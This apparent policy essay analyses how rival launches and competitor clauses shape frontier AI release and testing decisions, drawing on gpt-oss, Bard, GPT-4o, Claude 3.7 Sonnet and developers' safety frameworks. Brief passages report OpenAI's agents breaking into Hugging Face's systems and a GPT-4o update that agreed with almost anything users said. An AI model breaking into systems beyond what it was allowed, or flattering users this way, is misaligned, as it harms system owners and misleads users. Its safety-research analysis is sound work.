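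The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from METR and two other reviewers.

The second question became easier to answer while OpenAI was still testing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of that model, by about 3 to 5 points on average across four benchmarks. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Their launches strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although they did not make it any less capable. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance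 the open frontier, because one or more existing open models came close to the fine-tuned version on most tests.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which made the comparison fairly cautious. But they compared only test scores, and acknowledged that a model might also add risk by being easier to run or retrain. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. An attacker who can't run a larger rival gains something from gpt-oss even if the two models score equally.

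### When each release becomes the next baseline

Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could use it as a baseline. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best open model scores 60 on a biology test and that models become seriously dangerous at 80. If five developers then release models in turn, each scoring four points higher than the last, the fifth model reaches 80, even though each developer can truthfully claim to have made only a small advance.

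Wallace and colleagues warned about this themselves and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. A fixed threshold would stop the sequence only if all developers had similar thresholds and kept to them. If the least cautious developer published a model that scored 80, that score would become the baseline for everyone else.

### The unilateralist's curse

This problem is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If several people can each take an action that affects all the others, and each relies on their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good. People make mistakes in both directions, but the action happens if even one person is too optimistic. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's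 Curse*, compares this to auctions, in which the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish it has a 20% chance of wrongly believing the opposite. With one developer, the chance of release is 20%. With five who judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the chance of release is 67%. With ten, it is 89%, although each developer is as careful as before. If five developers decided by majority vote instead, at least three would have to be wrong for the model to be released, and the chance of that is about 6%.

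Real developers do not judge independently, because they use many of the same tests and read each other's reports. This shared evidence makes it less likely that one developer will be wrong alone, but more likely that all of them will be wrong together. Developers also have motives besides the common good, and one that expects to gain customers or prestige from a release has a reason to accept a favourable estimate of its risk.

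GPT-2 followed the same pattern when the two Brown students published their replication, though no one showed that this did harm.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that, by their own admission, the historical record does not clearly support this principle. A rule that restrains someone who is too optimistic also restrains someone who is right when everyone else is too cautious. However, a developer that publishes weights too early cannot take them back, whereas one that waits unnecessarily can still publish later, although researchers and defenders will have gone without the model in the meantime.

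### Licence terms and release criteria

The least cautious developer can decide for the others, so each developer's requirements for publishing weights matter. Meta's licence for Llama 4 mostly covers what happens after publication. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists its main terms. Anyone who redistributes the model must display "Built with Llama", and the name of any model built from it must begin with "Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still need Meta's permission. The licence has also denied people and companies based in the European Union rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. These terms do not specify how dangerous a model would have to be for Meta to keep its weights private.

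OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, together with a usage policy. OpenAI's two questions come closer to a release criterion because a bad enough answer could have stopped the release. But OpenAI has not published the threshold in the first question, and the answer to the second changes whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

For the second question, OpenAI used the scores of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The comparison did not take into account how those companies had decided to release their models, so the result would have been the same whether they had tested them thoroughly for misuse or not at all. A developer that argues from marginal risk therefore relies on its rivals' release decisions, even if it does not know how they made them.

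## Launches brought forward by rivals, 2022 to 2025

A rival's launch can also affect how long a developer tests its own model, because the developer may lose customers with each further week of testing. It is hard to prove that this pressure changed a particular release, since AI companies launch so often that almost every release follows a rival's. Internal documents or staff accounts that link the change to the rival are stronger evidence than timing alone. This evidence is strong for Google's chatbot Bard and weaker for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

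### Google and Bard

Google unveiled LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021, but let only a few people outside the company try it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. When Google's staff asked in December whether the company had missed an opportunity, its research chief, Jeff Dean, said wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up (Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that the internal version of LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google had a higher bar for quality (PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search, latency and Google's $180bn bet*). Both men were defending Google's slowness, but their explanations agree that the company was worried about bad answers, whether false or offensive, which are a different problem from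 dual-use capabilities.

Google changed its plans within weeks of ChatGPT's debut. A New York Times report, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, describes an internal slide presentation from the period. Senior executives met less than two weeks after the debut to discuss Google's AI projects, and Pichai declared a "code red". Google now intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. According to another part of the report, reprinted in Khaleej Times, Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in a release, according to the slides.

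*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, draws on interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. At a meeting in December, its AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, said that engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety, but that 80 or 85% on fairness, instead of 99%, might be enough for a launch.

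Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, just under ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It first gave a lightweight version to trusted testers. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that their feedback would help Bard meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness", but did not mention ChatGPT. That month an employee begged colleagues not to launch Bard, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled members of her team who had judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google opened it to the public soon afterwards as an "experiment".

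Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to her reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's decisions is strong. It includes internal slides from the time, the accounts of many employees, and Pichai's later confirmation of the pressure, reported in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. It is less clear how much earlier Bard appeared as a result. Google had already planned to show a third version of AI Test Kitchen, its app for trying experimental products, in May 2023, so more of the public might have used a Google chatbot that year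 anyway.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Three people said in a Washington Post report that staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week.

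A member of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback would not have helped if the tests were too short to find a danger. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had initially held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

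OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference began. Nobody quoted in the Post's report gave the conference as the reason for the date, but the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before it. If so, OpenAI shortened its tests because of what it expected a rival to announce rather than a product already on the market.

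In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing time had shrunk further. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models, with fewer resources and less thorough tests. Testers had six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was racing, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework, which now included a clause about competitors.

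Eight people gave similar accounts, which is good evidence that the tests became shorter. It is weaker evidence of why, because they describe pressure from competition in general rather than from any particular launch. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, because GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while by 2025 OpenAI was also releasing many smaller updates, which may need less testing.

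In spring 2025 an OpenAI employee boasted that the company had never shipped an update to GPT-4o's main version so quickly and that "Releases are accelerating". Days later OpenAI withdrew the update because it made the model agree with almost anything users told it, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Excessive agreement is not a dual-use capability, though, and longer tests for bioweapons knowledge would not have caught it.

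Tech Times (2025) reported that OpenAI declared its own "code red" in late 2025 after Google launched Gemini 3. Such a declaration shows that a company feels pressure, but showing that the company also changed its reviews requires evidence like Google's slides.

### The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help users create bioweapons unless it had the right safeguards. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Anthropic was about to close an investment round valuing it at more than $60 billion.

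According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Anthropic's "frontier red team", which looks for dangerous capabilities, tested the model from a hotel room during a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. Outside biosecurity experts worked with the team, and Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer.

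The team was trying to determine whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached AI Safety Level 3 in Anthropic's policy. A model at level 2 may give instructions for a biological weapon, but they are unreliable or no more detailed than what a search engine finds. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been at level 3, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards, and in the meantime weaken the model, block some answers or not release it. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was below level 3.

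Some tests for this question are slow. Anthropic has described uplift trials in which people have up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. If the team needed a trial like that, 72 hours would have left little time to prepare it and score the plans.

Anthropic released the model on 24 February, a little later than expected. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition. xAI had launched Grok 3 a week earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later. This account comes from Amodei and his company and flatters them, except for the detail that the safety staff themselves offered to rush. Competitive pressure can shorten tests without an executive ordering it if employees assume the launch date is fixed.

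An outside audit after the release found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted every attempt to get around its refusals, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025). The audit tested the model's safeguards, but the question in February was what the model could do for someone who got past them. The next large model, Claude Opus 4, made the staff's concern look reasonable. Anthropic launched it in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

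### A model of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described this pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

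A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between them. A team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and does not mind who wins safely when *e* is 0.

Suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's skill, and A leads by *d*. If A chooses safety level *s*, B can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so B can gain at most about *s* − *d* by overtaking. If B lets A win, B gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. B will therefore overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so A must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), that limit is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.25, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8.

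The model's main result is that hostility between teams and additional teams can make disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners affects speed more than skill does. Surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. Two fully hostile teams, each with a skill drawn at random between 0 and 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows its own skill or the other's. If both skills are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one-third. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because the two skills are more often close together than far apart, and a team with a narrow lead has to give up almost all its safety to stay ahead.

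In this example, the risk rises just as much if each team learns only its own skill, so keeping secrets from rivals would not undo the increase.

Google's experience fits the model only loosely. Google already had a capable chatbot, so it mainly learnt from ChatGPT how much people wanted one. The model also describes a single race with one winner, whereas chatbot companies compete through repeated launches. Google was behind in 2022, but in 2025 its own launch alarmed OpenAI.

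### When waiting is stable

An announcement can change a rival's choice, as a simpler example with invented payoffs shows. Developers A and B each have a new model and can either launch it now or wait three months to finish testing. If both wait, each gets 10. Launching now lowers a developer's payoff by 4 because of expected accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. A developer that launches alone gains extra customers worth 3, and the one left behind loses 6.

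| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 9 |
| A launches now | A gets 9, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

As long as A expects B to wait, A should wait too, because waiting gives it 10 and launching gives it 9. The same is true for B, so waiting is stable. Then B announces that it will launch next week. Waiting would now give A 4 and launching would give it 6, so A also launches, though its model is no safer than before. Even a rumour can be enough to make A launch, because with these payoffs A does better to launch as soon as it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will.

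The announcement leaves both developers with 6 instead of 10, but B may still have a reason to make it if B has less to lose from an untested launch. If such a launch reduces B's payoff by only 1, B gets 12 by launching alone and 9 if A follows. It then gains on average by launching if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A will hold back. Dean's remark about reputational risk described this kind of difference between Google and a start-up. A launch can also bring a rival's launch forward when the developer has made no such calculation, and Pichai recalls that ChatGPT appeared without much fanfare.

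If the extra customers are worth 5 instead of 3, launching alone is worth 11, and the developers no longer wait, even without an announcement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by launching whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had waited.

If being left behind instead lowers A's payoff by only 3, A gets 7 by waiting after B's launch and 6 by following, so it keeps testing. A delay of about a week, like Anthropic's, probably does a company less harm than one of several months. Amodei has also said that Anthropic felt no need for a "code red" in late 2025 partly because it sells mainly to businesses. This suggests that Anthropic expected to lose less from a rival's launch than a company with a mass-market chatbot would.

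Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield consider how to keep developers in the "both wait" position in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that customers, courts and regulators normally make companies pay for unsafe products, but may not make AI developers pay enough, partly because customers find it hard to judge how safe a system is. In the example, the cost of 4 includes only harm the developer pays for, so a further 20 borne by the public would not change either developer's best choice.

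They list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate by waiting, each corresponding to part of the example: the developers trust each other to wait, both gain more from waiting, each loses less if its rival launches alone, each gains less by launching alone itself, and both suffer more if both launch. One of their proposals is to open AI development to more oversight. This doesn't contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, because the two papers consider different information. Evidence that a rival is still testing makes waiting safer for A, while evidence that the rival's model is nearly as good may make A hurry.

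Trust keeps developers waiting only until one of them launches, but a penalty can keep the others waiting after that. If a regulator imposed a penalty of 3 for an untested launch, A would get only 3 by following B and 4 by continuing to wait, so it would finish its tests even after B's announcement. A developer's own safety policy could have the same effect if the consequences of breaking it were serious enough, but a competitor clause can remove those consequences as soon as a rival launches.

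## What the developers' written policies require, and what they say about rivals

A safety policy can keep a developer testing after a rival launches a model only if it sets clear conditions for release and limits who can waive them. The leading developers publish these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them. OpenAI last published its Preparedness Framework in full in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July.

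### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds for each danger OpenAI tracks. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger. For biology, OpenAI judges how much a model helps a novice by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's latest model doesn't make the High threshold harder to reach. A rival's model can still affect which safeguards OpenAI then requires.

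Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, so the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. Critical: without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | None |
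| Biological threshold | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the engineering of a threat without human help | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them. Novel weapons: replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Before internal deployment | High: security controls and, for cyber, safeguards against the model's own harmful actions if internal use is large-scale. Critical: safeguards during development | A responsible officer approves relevant decisions. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research |
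| Before outside release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | For models past a weapons threshold, protections at least as strong as those it already uses. A published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
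| Who can overrule | The board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk |

To decide on a release, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold, and treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the scores and can ask for slower tests, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the planned safeguards and may recommend release, more testing or different terms of access. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

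OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both treat restricted release as a possible safeguard, but neither requires it at a particular threshold. Under its policy, OpenAI can argue that a model will refuse dangerous requests even under attack, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Anthropic's existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, combine misuse classifiers with exemptions for trusted users. A developer can therefore meet its policy by restricting who gets a model instead of perfecting the safeguards for everyone.

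The policies are less clear about how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one. But it objected that OpenAI had not stated how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic is similarly vague. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

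Anthropic explains its decisions mainly in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. Under the 30-day rule for internal models, staff may already be using a model when its risk analysis appears. At least 200 employees receive each report unredacted. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its mission, can also request a review.

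### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced changes to its framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* put it more mildly, saying OpenAI was "looking to evolve" the framework. The announcement came with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post about the safeguards OpenAI had added after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

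The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework was least complete for Critical models. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. If a model did reach Critical, OpenAI would halt its further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity under the 2025 definition. The post says the safeguards must cover both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and concludes that Astra's are sufficient for release. It explains OpenAI's decision about Astra but does not set a general standard that outsiders could use to check the next model.

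OpenAI has since described stricter procedures in other posts. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It wanted this documentation to approach a safety case, which is a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. It was still working on a framework to formalise these practices.

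OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) now requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outsiders. Under the 2025 framework, most safeguards against misuse applied only when a model went to outsiders. OpenAI also now trains frontier models without live internet access. But it writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, which leaves unclear which decisions the group must review.

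OpenAI also disbanded the Preparedness team, which ran the framework, in late July and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which cited the Financial Times. The company still describes the framework as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. No single team is now responsible for testing, though this does not show that testing became weaker.

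### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have policies of the same kind. All three revise them, so the terms they published in 2025 may have changed.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set a cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Its weapons threshold covers similar help to people with low to medium resources who want biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model that has reached a threshold, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate. The company also planned to review large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for automated research. Under a brief clause in the framework's February 2025 version, the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether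 other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-defended corporate network, or the spread of known biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill. If a model would "uniquely enable" a route to such an outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would help significantly without making the outcome possible, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. Senior managers make the decision. The word "uniquely" makes the first test partly one of marginal risk, so a rival's release can change the result.

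In August 2025 xAI set a criterion for biological risk that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This measures how often the safeguards fail but not how much harm a failure could do. A more capable model could meet the same criterion and still be more dangerous, because the few answers it gave would be more useful to an attacker.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

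Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, was the strictest of these as written. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to wait, even if its rivals did not.

The pledge was less absolute than many readers thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts, however, that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself permanently.

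Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In its announcement (2026), Anthropic said the update reflected what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

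For the novel biological weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the industry than it plans to take itself. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. Its industry recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that attackers, including well-funded teams, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before going ahead, but it now has to carry out its own plan and explain the remaining risk.

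Version 3.0 also introduced an appendix on competitors. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same argument about its own model. Anthropic will then wait until its precautions reduce risk at least as much as its competitors' precautions do.

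A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has contributed to a dramatic acceleration, in which progress moves at twice its previous pace and seems likely to speed up further. A model that could help a team build a novel biological weapon, or attack thousands of companies, but could not automate research to that degree would not meet this definition, so neither promise to delay would apply.

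The promises also do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to wait in this case, because it has no significant lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. Under the 2025 version, it would have had to wait for its own safeguards unless it first changed the policy.

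Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026, and under its current policy it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Anthropic can also decide when to end a voluntary pause.

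Anthropic replaced the old pledge with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is progress on a safeguard, although Anthropic set the goal and assessed the result itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the reports and the roadmap are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

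### The terms of the competitor clauses

OpenAI's clause applies if another frontier developer creates or releases a system at the High or Critical capability level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then change the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

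The condition about overall risk matters most, because OpenAI could relax its safeguards, remain more protective than a rival, and still make attacks noticeably easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%. If an attacker tries both models and the safeguards fail independently, the attacker will get help from at least one model 52.5% of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 60%, that figure would rise to 70%.

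OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, although it can judge a rival's model and safeguards only from outside. The clause has no expiry date that would require OpenAI to restore the stronger safeguards.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions do not apply to this part of the assessment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which may include this comparison, but the comparison can affect the original choice of safeguards without OpenAI ever announcing that it has lowered them.

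Anthropic's policy sets conditions on how the company justifies going ahead, not on its safeguards. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, and justifies continuing partly because its own contribution (the marginal risk) is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

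Anthropic's policy requires more disclosure than OpenAI's clause and involves people above the chief executive. But Anthropic does not promise in these circumstances to remain more protective than the competitor, or to go ahead only if overall risk stays the same. It commits only to the protections it has promised regardless of what competitors do.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard. It does not promise to delay a release in the meantime.

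### Whether such clauses make sense

Anthropic justifies the new policy by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, it argues, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic said at the time that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

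This argument works only if Anthropic's presence at the front makes other developers safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that a leading company can start a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

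Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this is a bad bargain. He argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. He also wants Amodei to state whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. The answer matters for competitor clauses because someone who objects only to pausing alone should want an agreement that makes the clause unnecessary, while someone who opposes any long pause would go ahead even with such an agreement.

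GovAI's more modest defence is that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. A pledge that everyone expects the company to abandon under pressure gives outsiders false confidence. But a pledge can influence a company even if the company might eventually break it, because breaking it is embarrassing and staff can object. Staff have less to object to once the policy permits the exception.

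GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable reports or reviews. Each developer could then cite another's policy to justify its own. If all of them adopted Anthropic's appendix, each would promise to match the others' precautions only after seeing strong evidence that every other developer could contain the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It hopes such promises will become useful if developers publish convincing evidence of their own precautions.

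Events in autumn 2026 suggest that a leading company can pause briefly on its own. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI said it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next models by six weeks. These pauses do not show whether a company could sustain a pause for a year while a rival took its customers. Commercial pressure on Anthropic has grown since its stock market debut on 19 November, and the people who would approve an argument from marginal risk now oversee a listed company.

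Anthropic and OpenAI both now want rules that would make competitor clauses less necessary. Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. They argue that more careful companies would then face no competitive disadvantage, but they did not specify who would enforce the standards. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, though OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

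### Release rules in the European Union and California

Two sets of public rules already apply when a developer releases a frontier model. One is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

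Under that chapter, a developer of one of the most capable models must define in advance what level of risk it will accept. It must then assess the model and may put it on the EU market only if the risks are within that level. If they are not, it must take further measures, which can include restricting access or withholding the model. It also gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release.

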